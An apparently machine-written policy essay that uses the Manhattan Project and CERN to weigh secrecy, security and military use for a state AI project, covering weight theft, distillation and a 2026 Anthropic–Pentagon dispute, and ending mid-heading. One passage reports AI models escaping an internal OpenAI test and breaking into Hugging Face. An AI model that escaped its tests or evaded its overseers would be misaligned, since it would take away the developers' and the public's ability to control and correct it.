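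Scientists began the secrecy around fission research themselves. In February 1939, within weeks of hearing about fission, Leo Szilard tried to persuade physicists in America, Britain and France to hold back results that might help Germany. He failed, largely because the Americans could not reach an agreement with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work. A second attempt succeeded in June 1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review American papers on fission. The committee sent sensitive papers to only a few researchers and promised to publish them later under their original dates, so that the authors would not lose credit. According to Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the American rules, the government had not asked for either effort. In April 1940, an admiral had told the scientists to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

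One of the withheld papers showed that graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it a good material for a reactor. German physicists made the same measurement, got it wrong and chose heavy water instead, but could never get enough of it. This may be the clearest success of atomic secrecy, though it also depended on the German mistake.

Compartmentalisation, the rule that workers learn only what their own tasks require, also came from civilians. The scientists who ran the government's new research committee adopted it in 1940, partly to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. Groves later made the rule stricter. His staff split up blueprints and had some equipment made in one place and assembled in another so that no supplier could work out its purpose.

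The Army chose Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford partly because they were remote. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* describes the fences, the FBI background checks and the coloured badges that showed how much each person was allowed to know. Censors read all the mail at Los Alamos. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that opening Americans' domestic mail was illegal, so the Army had the scientists agree, nominally by choice, to leave their letters unsealed.

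Enemy spies were only one reason for these rules. Groves later testified that if he had told his leading scientists everything, they would have been "frittering from one thing to another". His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, said that secrecy was essential to prevent interference with the command. Congress was the most likely source of interference. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that the project's leaders thought the Germans probably could not stop the project even if they knew about it, but that a congressman could, by cutting the budget or forcing a public debate. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel threatened to do both unless somebody told him what the money was for. The secretary of war refused, and Engel gave way.

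The Manhattan Project was never completely secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) draws on the project's declassified official history, which counts more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorised people, mostly through careless talk. Oppenheimer told the Senate in December 1945 that he thought every physicist in the country had known a year earlier what Los Alamos was doing. They had guessed it from the list of people who had disappeared there. The secrecy rules mostly protected the details of the work.

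### What compartmentalisation cost

In February 1944 Szilard wrote down his complaints for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science. The most important example in *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944) concerns two groups at Columbia University that secrecy rules kept apart from the autumn of 1940. Szilard and Fermi were studying fission, while Harold Urey was working on ways to separate the explosive kind of uranium. Szilard and Fermi had already made the measurements which implied that a bomb made from separated uranium would weigh little, but they knew too little about Urey's work to realize this. A handful of British physicists who could talk freely to each other did realize it, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941.

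Szilard later told the Senate that without compartmentalisation the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe in June 1944, more than a year earlier than it did. This is hard to believe in full, because the industrial plants took years to build and an earlier insight would not by itself have shortened that. Szilard's memo was also too pessimistic elsewhere. He gave the Hanford reactors and one of the Oak Ridge plants about an even chance of working, and both worked. But the former secretary of the research committee, whose position gave him no obvious reason to exaggerate, also concluded that his organisation had probably carried compartmentalisation too far.

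The evidence for a smaller delay is better. The Navy had been developing its own method of enriching uranium, and Groves knew of its pilot plant in December 1942, but the Manhattan Project did not adopt the method until 1944. According to Szilard, it did so only because at least two scientists broke the rules and passed the information to Oppenheimer's staff.

Compartmentalisation also made the work more dangerous. Feynman recounts that Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, visited Oak Ridge and found workers wheeling around a tank of uranium solution, and that they planned to handle enriched uranium the same way. The Army had not told them that water slows neutrons, which lets a solution start a chain reaction with far less enriched uranium than a solid lump needs. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to make the plant safe. A colonel wanted him to give the staff rules without the physics, but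 Feynman insisted that nobody could follow the rules without understanding them, and the colonel gave in. Quist reports a different version from a veteran of the plant, who said that the engineers knew about the risk and that later measurements showed their original equipment to be safe. In both versions, people who needed to share information about a lethal hazard did so late and by luck.

Oppenheimer's partial remedy was to hold weekly meetings at Los Alamos where the senior scientists could discuss the whole problem, so the laboratory was fairly open internally while remaining closed to outsiders. This openness probably saved a lot of time, but it also meant that a spy among the senior staff could learn almost everything.

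### The Soviet agents

The US Department of Energy's history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* dates the first Soviet knowledge of Allied interest in a bomb to September 1941, almost a year before the Manhattan Engineer District existed. The source was probably a British official. A few months later a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, noticed that British and American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to warn him. Withholding research from publication had kept the graphite result from the Germans, but it also gave the Soviet Union a clue about the Allied work.

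Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who arrived with the British team, worked in the theoretical division at Los Alamos and passed on detailed information about the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, another physicist, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, confirmed and supplemented his information. According to *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025), material declassified in 2019 revealed a fourth agent there, the Army technician Oscar Seborer. Most of the spies volunteered for ideological reasons. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass did not know about each other, so catching one would not have exposed the others.

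The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, which was almost identical to the one the Americans had tested four years earlier, on 29 August 1949. OSTI estimates that espionage brought the test forward by at least 12 to 18 months. On that estimate, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to a little over five.

A delay of 12 to 18 months would matter much more in AI. At its current pace, METR's time horizon grows about tenfold in 12 months and more than thirtyfold in 18.

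Few AI researchers sympathize with the Chinese government as Fuchs did with the Soviet one. But a spy can also act out of distrust of his own side. Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. A project to give one government sole control of superintelligence might arouse the same fear in some of its staff, and background checks are poor at detecting people who change their minds after they join.

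### Information that is secret from birth

After the war Congress made atomic secrecy permanent through the Atomic Energy Act, which became law on 1 August 1946. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing their explosive material and on using that material to generate power. Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it until the government releases it, whereas other information normally becomes secret only when officials decide that it should be. The rule also applies to private citizens, so somebody who worked out part of a bomb design at home could in theory lose the right to possess their own notes.

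An early draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have restricted technical information but left basic science free. A witness warned senators that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion", and Congress ended up restricting nearly all information about atomic energy. In 1950 *Scientific American* destroyed 3,000 printed copies after the Atomic Energy Commission objected to parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1960s four companies gave up research on uranium centrifuges at the Commission's request. The government went to court to block publication only once, in 1979, over an article on the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive* magazine. It won a preliminary injunction but dropped the case when much the same information appeared elsewhere.

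This law would be hard to apply to AI. In 1946 the government owned nearly all the places that produced atomic knowledge, so most of it was secret anyway, whereas companies and universities all over the world produce AI knowledge. Congress could not separate dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge in 1946, and doing so would be even harder with AI, because the same mathematics is used to train models to attack networks and to read X-rays.

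Quist describes an exception that might suit AI better. For some methods of separating uranium, American rules let researchers work openly until a method shows a reasonable potential to produce useful quantities, and then impose secrecy. A similar rule for AI would leave research open until a test showed that a model had dangerous abilities. The rule would need a good test, and it would do nothing about ideas that researchers had published before anyone knew what they led to.

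### Why openness was cheap for CERN

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* states that the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and that its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". Members gave up very little by agreeing to publish, because the founders had limited the laboratory to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". This excluded the reactors and weapons that governments wanted to keep secret and companies wanted to own.

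A foreign government cannot turn a paper on the Higgs boson into a weapon or a product, and it would have to build a large accelerator to repeat the experiment. Physicists also make their careers by publishing, so they have their own reasons to follow CERN's rule that results be published. Even so, the two teams that found the particle kept their data from each other until shortly before the announcement, because two independent results are more convincing than one. That kind of secrecy lasts for months and makes the published result more reliable.

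CERN once produced something of enormous commercial value, the World Wide Web, and put the software in the public domain in 1993. It could afford to do this because its member states funded it. An AI laboratory that depended on sales could not afford to give away its best model, and even a publicly funded one would have to consider whether doing so was safe. CERN's rule of openness would therefore be much better suited to a laboratory that studied how models work or how to make them safe than to one that built the most capable models it could.

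### What an AI project would have to hide

A frontier AI project has at least five things a rival might want to know or take, and secrecy works very differently for each.

| What the project has | How hard it is to hide | How soon a rival could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Possible, but very hard against a determined state | Almost at once, given enough chips |
| Training methods | Hard, because many staff use them every day | After a training run of its own, perhaps months |
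| Research ideas | Very hard, because people carry them in their heads | Months, and often without any theft |
| Data centres | Almost impossible, though the work inside can stay secret | Slowly, because it has to get chips and power |
| Capabilities | Impossible for a product on sale, easier for an unreleased model | Months, by copying outputs or by knowing what to aim for |

The weights are the easiest of these to guard, because they sit in a few known places, but they are also worth the most to a thief. A trillion weights take up one or two terabytes, small enough for a portable drive. The usual standard for protecting them is a 2024 report for the research institute RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says the report identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights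 and defines five levels of security. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, level 1 holds off amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop a state that has made the laboratory its priority target. In May 2026 the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of what the top level would require in a data centre.

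The leading companies are well short of that. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for states. Based on that report, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, puts both companies at or just below level 3, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below it. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, recounts that in July a small security firm, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. Access to an employee's account is a common first step towards copying the weights, though it does not by itself provide them. Harjas concludes that racing makes no sense until the companies can protect what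 they build, since a stolen automated researcher would wipe out the lead that was supposed to leave time for safety.

That conclusion is hard to avoid for anyone who supports a Manhattan Project because they believe America must stay ahead. A government could reply that only a state can provide level 5 security, as Aschenbrenner argued. The government would still have to start with the companies' existing staff, computers and code.

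Training methods and research ideas spread more easily than weights. A later RAND report describes "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, as "far harder to contain" because they are scattered across code, documents, messages and people. A complete training method, with its data, code and settings, is too long to memorise, but an idea may fit into one sentence, and an engineer who changes jobs cannot forget it. A laboratory could compartmentalise its research, but it would then risk the same loss as Columbia in 1940, when each group had half of the answer. Using AI agents as researchers would not remove this problem. The laboratory could control exactly what each agent sees, but an agent could not connect its work with results it had not seen.

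Rivals also find ideas for themselves once they know that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and kept the method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its training method. DeepSeek may have started before OpenAI's announcement, so the gap may understate how long copying takes, but it suggests that keeping such a method secret delays rivals by months at most.

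Large data centres can hardly be kept secret, because each draws as much power as a city and anybody can buy satellite pictures of it. The Manhattan Project's plants were also hard to hide. Early in 1945, seven visiting Indian scientists alarmed Groves's security staff by asking to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. They said they had deduced what the Americans were doing, as any technical person might. Knowing where a data centre is does not help a rival much, however, because the rival still needs the chips. Chips are therefore the one asset that a government can deny to others without keeping it secret, by restricting exports.

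Whenever a company sells access to a model, it exposes the model's capabilities. A rival can ask the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In September 2026, three American security agencies warned that six Chinese companies were doing this on an industrial scale to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes the method as an attempt to capture a model's reasoning as well as its answers. There seems to be no reliable public figure for how much time distillation saves.

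Like Los Alamos, a government AI project could operate without customers. By keeping its model to itself, it could avoid distillation, in which others train their models on its outputs. But it would lose the revenue that now pays for much of frontier AI, and it would not have millions of users finding the model's faults.

### What happens to outside checks

Secrecy slows copying, but it also keeps out people who might notice that something has gone wrong. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, announced that an autonomous attacker had got into its systems. A few days later OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was its own models, which had escaped from an internal test (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). The public first heard about the attack from its victim, which shows the value of having outsiders who can notice a problem.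 In a sealed government facility, the models might never have reached Hugging Face. But if something similar had happened entirely inside the facility, outsiders would have had no way to learn of it, and the managers would have had good reasons not to tell them.

Secrecy removed checks on the Manhattan Project's purpose as well as on its safety. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was not close to building a bomb, and a public or a Congress that knew about the project could have asked whether to continue. In July 1945 Szilard asked Edward Teller to sign a petition against using the bomb. Teller declined, but replied that the one cause he felt entitled to work for was lifting the secrecy so that people could learn the broad facts. A secret AI project would raise the same problem more acutely, because whoever controlled the system could use it against political opponents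 at home before most people knew it existed.

Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers look for flaws and prevents any single company or government from controlling the model. It also lets anyone strip out the safeguards. The developer cannot take the weights back, whereas a government can declassify a secret later. This is a reason to start with more secrecy than seems necessary, provided that somebody has the power to lift it. However, officials rarely suffer for classifying too much, so information tends to stay secret longer than it needs to.

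In a memorandum of July 1944, Niels Bohr argued that continued secrecy about the bomb was a mistake and that only an open exchange of information could prevent an arms race. Roosevelt and Churchill both heard his argument but were not persuaded. The secret had already reached Moscow, which somewhat strengthens Bohr's case, though nobody knows whether Stalin would have been open in return.

### Releasing some things and restricting others

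Few people now propose either complete secrecy or complete openness, and the nuclear scientists had abandoned both by the end of 1945. That November, a committee of senior project scientists worked out rules for declassifying wartime documents. Unlike the wartime system, these rules treated danger as a matter of degree. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 went further. The 1946 law had allowed the government to release information only without "adversely affecting" security, while the new law required only that there be no "undue risk". Companies that wanted to build reactors could apply for permits to see the secret data they needed.

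AI companies use a similar system, which they call tiered access. They give the public a version of a model with strong safeguards and let selected users do more. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had crossed the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would release the model broadly but at first give only trusted testers its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. The Centre for Future Generations also proposes tiers for its European laboratory.

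Tiered access helps limit misuse by customers, but it does not protect the model's weights, and a thief who took them would get all of the model's abilities. It also leaves the company to decide who counts as trusted, whereas permits under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 at least came from a public body that did not sell reactors.

Another compromise is to keep information secret from the public but give official examiners access. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, calls for independent examiners to be present inside companies when key decisions are made. It points out that the Pentagon already posts inspectors in its contractors' factories rather than waiting for weapons to fail. It also calls for a common scale of hazards, like those for nuclear sites and biological laboratories, so that safeguards increase with the danger. The proposal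 would restore some of the oversight that Groves avoided. Each examiner is another person who could leak, and examiners who spend years inside a company may come to see things its way, but banks and nuclear plants have managed these risks for decades.

Delaying the publication of research findings can provide much of the protection that permanent secrecy would. Breit's committee promised authors that their papers would appear eventually. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program normally tell its maker, wait for a repair and then publish. Both arrangements assume that the need for secrecy will end.

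### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They added that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and that both companies will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

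Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them had little downside, much as publishing does for CERN. Outsiders could then examine the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack was extremely easy to check, because it ran in a few hours and anybody with the code could watch it recover keys. The AES result was subtler and took experts to check. In December, by contrast, Anthropic withheld its methods, presumably because the affected cryptography protects real systems.

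This secrecy arose without any of the Manhattan Project's controls. The government had not commissioned the research, did not own it and apparently did not have to order anyone to keep quiet. If the models had found a better way to build a hydrogen bomb, the 1946 Act would have made the result Restricted Data as soon as they produced it, but no such law covers cryptography. Quist cites the philosopher Sissela Bok, who wrote in 1982 that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, was trying to extend the "born secret" idea to cryptography by voluntary agreement. In the early 1980s the agency persuaded some academics to submit papers for review before publication.

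The closest precedent predates the Manhattan Project. Weart, a historian of physics, notes that Szilard had been thinking about nuclear energy and secrecy since 1933, years before anyone else took the combination seriously. In 1936 Szilard assigned his patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1940 researchers voluntarily censored their own work. In both cases private researchers found something dangerous, decided for themselves to withhold it and turned to a friendly government, much as the two AI companies did.

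Some of the differences favour the companies. American physicists said nothing in public, and their silence gave Flerov his clue. The companies announced that the weaknesses exist so that everyone can start replacing the affected systems, but this also told every rival that there is something to find. Two laboratories had already found such weaknesses separately, and according to the statement, "American labs are not the only research labs". The secret may not last long, but it only has to last until most users have switched. Even then, anyone who has stored intercepted messages could still try to read them.

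Breit's committee shared the withheld papers with a circle of scientists and promised to publish them, whereas the companies have given no date for publication. The US government, which has large eavesdropping agencies, knows about weaknesses that most of the world's users cannot identify. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes this knowledge as becoming the private holding of two companies and the officials they consult. The article also shows how little information outsiders had. On 2 December, the NSA issued its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but a joint statement it issued with two other agencies that day found no immediate and widespread threat. Users had to decide how urgently to act without knowing which of their systems were affected.

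When Breit set up his committee in 1940, scientists chose for themselves what to withhold. Two years later, the Army took over the uranium work, and Groves began making those decisions.

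## Military or civilian purpose

The Manhattan Project was created to build a weapon for the Army, while CERN's member states barred their laboratory from military work, though neither project was entirely military or civilian. The founders of an AI laboratory would also have to decide its purpose, but the military and civilian uses of AI are much harder to separate.

### The handover to civilians in 1947

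In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run atomic energy in peacetime. Many of the project's scientists lobbied against it, and Congress passed a rival bill, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Five civilian commissioners took over from Groves at the start of 1947.

The new Atomic Energy Commission continued to make weapons. The Act allowed it to produce bombs if the president consented at least once a year, and required a military officer to head its weapons division. The United States had 13 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 31,000 twenty years later, nearly all built by the Commission. The Commission also shipped radioactive isotopes to hospitals and helped companies build power reactors.

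Civilian control still mattered. The Commission kept custody of the bombs, and when the armed forces asked for them in 1948, President Truman refused. The Act had put civilians in charge, but the work was still largely for the military. People who want a "civilian" AI project should say whether they mean civilian control or civilian purpose, since a civilian ministry can run a laboratory whose main customer is the army.

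### Why CERN's founders excluded military work

CERN's convention bans military work and also limits the organisation to a list of activities. CERN may build and run accelerators for research on high-energy particles, study cosmic rays, do theoretical work, train researchers and help scientists from different countries to cooperate. Designing a power reactor would fall outside the list, even if the reactor had no military use. The list probably matters more in practice than the ban, because the convention does not define "military requirements" and the list usually makes a definition unnecessary.

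A presentation on the laboratory's governance, CERN (2017), gives two founding aims: to restore Europe's scientific pre-eminence and to get European states to collaborate peacefully after the war. Military work would have made both harder because it would have required secrecy, and several of the founding states could hardly have shared military secrets with each other. West Germany was still under Allied restrictions on nuclear research when planning began, Sweden and Switzerland were neutral, and Yugoslavia was communist. In Geneva, opponents of the laboratory forced a referendum in June 1953, partly out of concern for Swiss neutrality. Voters backed the laboratory by more than two to one.

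Britain and France had their own atomic programmes, which they did not want to share. The convention did not restrict these, because its ban on military work applies to the organisation and not to its members. Under Article III, a member may withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952 and France in 1960. CERN could still employ people from national atomic programmes for its civilian work. John Adams, who led the construction of its first large accelerator, came from Harwell, Britain's atomic research establishment.

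### What the United States gained from CERN

When Isidor Rabi proposed regional laboratories to UNESCO in June 1950, he was an American delegate and an adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission. The previous autumn, he and Fermi had told the Commission that the hydrogen bomb was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

The historian John Krige argues in *American Hegemony and the Postwar Reconstruction of Science in Europe* (2006) that Rabi's initiative also suited American foreign policy. Washington wanted Western Europe to be strong in science and firmly on its side. A shared accelerator laboratory would help rebuild European physics and bring West German physicists back into international research, on questions far from weapons and in full view of their colleagues. Because CERN would publish its results, American physicists would benefit too. In Krige's account, the laboratory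 was useful to the United States in the Cold War partly because it did no military work.

Other historians give the Europeans more credit. The first volume of the official *History of CERN* (1987), which Krige co-wrote, traces the laboratory to a coalition of European physicists and science administrators, some of whom were already making plans when Rabi spoke. Bruno Strasser (2009) argues that the Swiss government had its own reasons for wanting a laboratory it could present as neutral. Krige also thinks that Europeans helped to shape American influence, so the historians differ largely in emphasis. In any case, the United States did not join CERN and had no vote on its Council.

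A CERN for AI could avoid military work and still serve the foreign policy of the states that fund it. Its European supporters say openly that they want to depend less on America and China.

### One model for many uses

The materials help to separate civilian from military nuclear work. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, whereas bombs usually need about 90 per cent, and inspectors can measure the difference. Designing a weapon also takes knowledge that running a power station does not. The separation is only partial, because the same centrifuges can make both kinds of uranium, and reaching 5 per cent takes well over half the work of reaching 90.

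Model weights have no equivalent of uranium's enrichment level. The same model can write software for a hospital, summarise intercepted messages for a spy agency and look for security flaws in either organisation's computers. Finding a flaw is most of the work of repairing or exploiting it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites news reports that both the National Security Agency and NASA began using the model at about that time.

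Developers can make a model refuse certain requests, but these refusals often depend on the topic, and the same question can have an innocent or a dangerous purpose. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. The order does not give the prompts, but presumably some of them resembled questions that a maker of biological weapons might ask. Anthropic had to arrange suitable access for the agency.

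AI has also spread from civilian to military users, the reverse of nuclear technology. Governments built reactors and bombs first, and companies later adapted reactors to generate electricity. According to a 2023 essay from the Indian think tank ORF, private companies and open-source projects have done much of the work in AI, so no government has the monopoly that the United States briefly had in 1945. An army can now buy or download a civilian model and adapt it.

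According to the law firm CMS, the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it may apply if a police force or border agency uses the same system. A regulator can work with a rule based on purpose because it can ask what each user is doing. A laboratory, however, has to decide whether to build the system before it knows who all the users will be.

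### What a ban could still cover

A ban on military work at an AI laboratory would have to apply to things people can observe, most obviously its customers, how they use its models, its funding and its staff.

| What the ban covers | How an outsider could check | What might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Contracts and sales records | Armed forces that buy through another company |
| Uses | Records of what users ask the model to do | Work on classified systems |
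| Funding | Published accounts | Civilian grants for work that armies also want |
| Staff | Employment contracts and declarations of outside work | Researchers who leave to join an arms company |

CERN has rules of the last two kinds. Its staff may not take instructions from any government, and its director-general may accept gifts only if their conditions fit the organisation's purposes. An AI laboratory could copy both rules almost word for word. It could also adopt a list of permitted activities, which might allow research on how models work but not training them to select targets.

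Customers and uses are harder to control. CERN's duty to publish its results supports its ban on military work, because outsiders can see what the laboratory has been doing. If an AI laboratory published its model's weights, outsiders could examine the model, but any army could use it too. Keeping the weights private and selling access would let the laboratory turn armies away, but someone would have to monitor what the remaining customers did.

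Dozens of German universities have adopted a similar ban, called a *Zivilklausel* (civil clause), which commits them to research for peaceful purposes. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, formed in 2009 by merging a university with a former nuclear research centre, inherited such a commitment for the research centre's share of its work but not for the university's, so its staff could be under different rules. In 2024 Bavaria prohibited its universities from having civil clauses. CERN's member governments could not drop their ban as easily, because all of them must accept any amendment to the convention.

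### The two limits Anthropic wanted to keep

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested a far narrower ban, on only two uses. Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. According to the California court's order, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had offered them dedicated Claude Gov models since March 2025. The Pentagon's security agency gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed defence customers to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations.

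That autumn, the Department of Defense told Anthropic to make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address.

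Anthropic had no way to enforce these limits and would have had to trust the Pentagon to obey them. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

Pentagon officials still objected. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never have a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to accept, or he would label it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. His deputy for research, Emil Michael, later testified that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions, but that the Pentagon would have had to phone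 the company for permission in real time.

Both sides had reasonable concerns. Few commanders would want to ask a supplier's permission during an operation, but a supplier that can neither observe nor enforce a limit has to rely on the customer's word. Letting Anthropic verify compliance would have given it more knowledge of military operations, and the arrangement would have looked more like the "operational veto" that the Pentagon feared. An independent inspector with a security clearance might have satisfied both sides, though there is no sign in the court's account that either proposed one.

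Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, began to end their use of the technology, so a disagreement over two military uses disrupted unrelated civilian work.

Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. One company's refusal could keep its own model out of certain uses, but the armed forces could still get AI for them from other suppliers. CERN's ban on military work had the same limitation, since its members could build bombs elsewhere.

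### Two courts and two laws

The government excluded Anthropic under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, so one court was able to uphold an exclusion a month after another court had struck one down.

The California case concerned a law that lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin held that the law covered covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, but not openly insisting on contract terms. By then the government had backed away from its original claim that Anthropic might have a back door into deployed models. Its lawyers argued instead that it did not trust the company, partly because of Anthropic's criticism in the press. Lin found that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, though she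 stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit was considering a separate exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court was reluctant to take over "judicial management" of how the department obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September a panel ruled two to one for the government. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk covered by the Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

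Some of the judges' concerns were close to Anthropic's own. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Amodei had given Claude's unreliability as a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons, while the judges treated its unpredictability as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude it altogether. Lin had already noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the Pentagon was still buying those.

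The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws, but they reflect very different attitudes to a company that publicly sets limits on the military. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the second ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. That alarm is unsurprising from a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, but other suppliers will presumably think harder before insisting on limits of their own.

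On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that American companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The panel's ruling still stood in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

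Anthropic's position was weak partly because it was a supplier trying to restrict its own government. At CERN, the governments restricted the laboratory, which was easy for them because they did not need it for their defence. Governments that believed advanced AI would decide wars would be much less willing to found a laboratory that they could not use for military purposes.

### The weapons laboratories and the European plans

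The Genesis Mission combines military and civilian purposes. The Department of Energy, which runs it, took over the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work in 1977 through a short-lived successor agency. Three of the department's 17 national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain nuclear weapons. The department's announcement listed the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile among the Mission's aims, alongside energy and basic science.

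At these laboratories, a single machine can have both military and civilian purposes. The giant laser at Livermore helps scientists check nuclear weapons without exploding them. In December 2022 it also produced the first controlled fusion reaction to release more energy than the laser delivered to the target, a result that interests people who want to generate electricity from fusion. AI that improves the simulations would help both groups.

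The National Nuclear Security Administration, the department agency that runs the three weapons laboratories, had also begun to use commercial AI. After Trump's order in February, it told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. The court's order does not describe this work, which may not have involved weapons.

European proposals for a CERN for AI mostly leave out CERN's ban on military work. The Centre for Future Generations wants the planned European laboratory to take on dual-use work, and lists reliable defence systems and protection against hybrid threats, such as sabotage and disinformation, among the benefits. The Centre calls for careful oversight of this work, but CERN could not do such work at all.

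This fits a wider change in Europe since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. France and Germany both have agencies dedicated to military AI. Oxford Analytica reports that more than 60% of investment in European defence AI goes to areas such as surveillance, reconnaissance and advanced analytics, which could also have civilian uses. The EU's current research programme, Horizon Europe, funds work with an exclusively civilian focus. In July 2025 the Commission proposed opening the next programme, which starts in 2028, to dual-use projects.

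The Élysée's announcement describes EFAI's work as "sovereign" research, which could include defence as well as medicine. All seven founding countries belong to NATO, so they have less diplomatic reason to ban military work than CERN's founders, who had to accommodate neutral countries and a communist one. They might have more reason to ban it if they later invited Switzerland, which the Centre names as a possible partner.

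## State control and private companies

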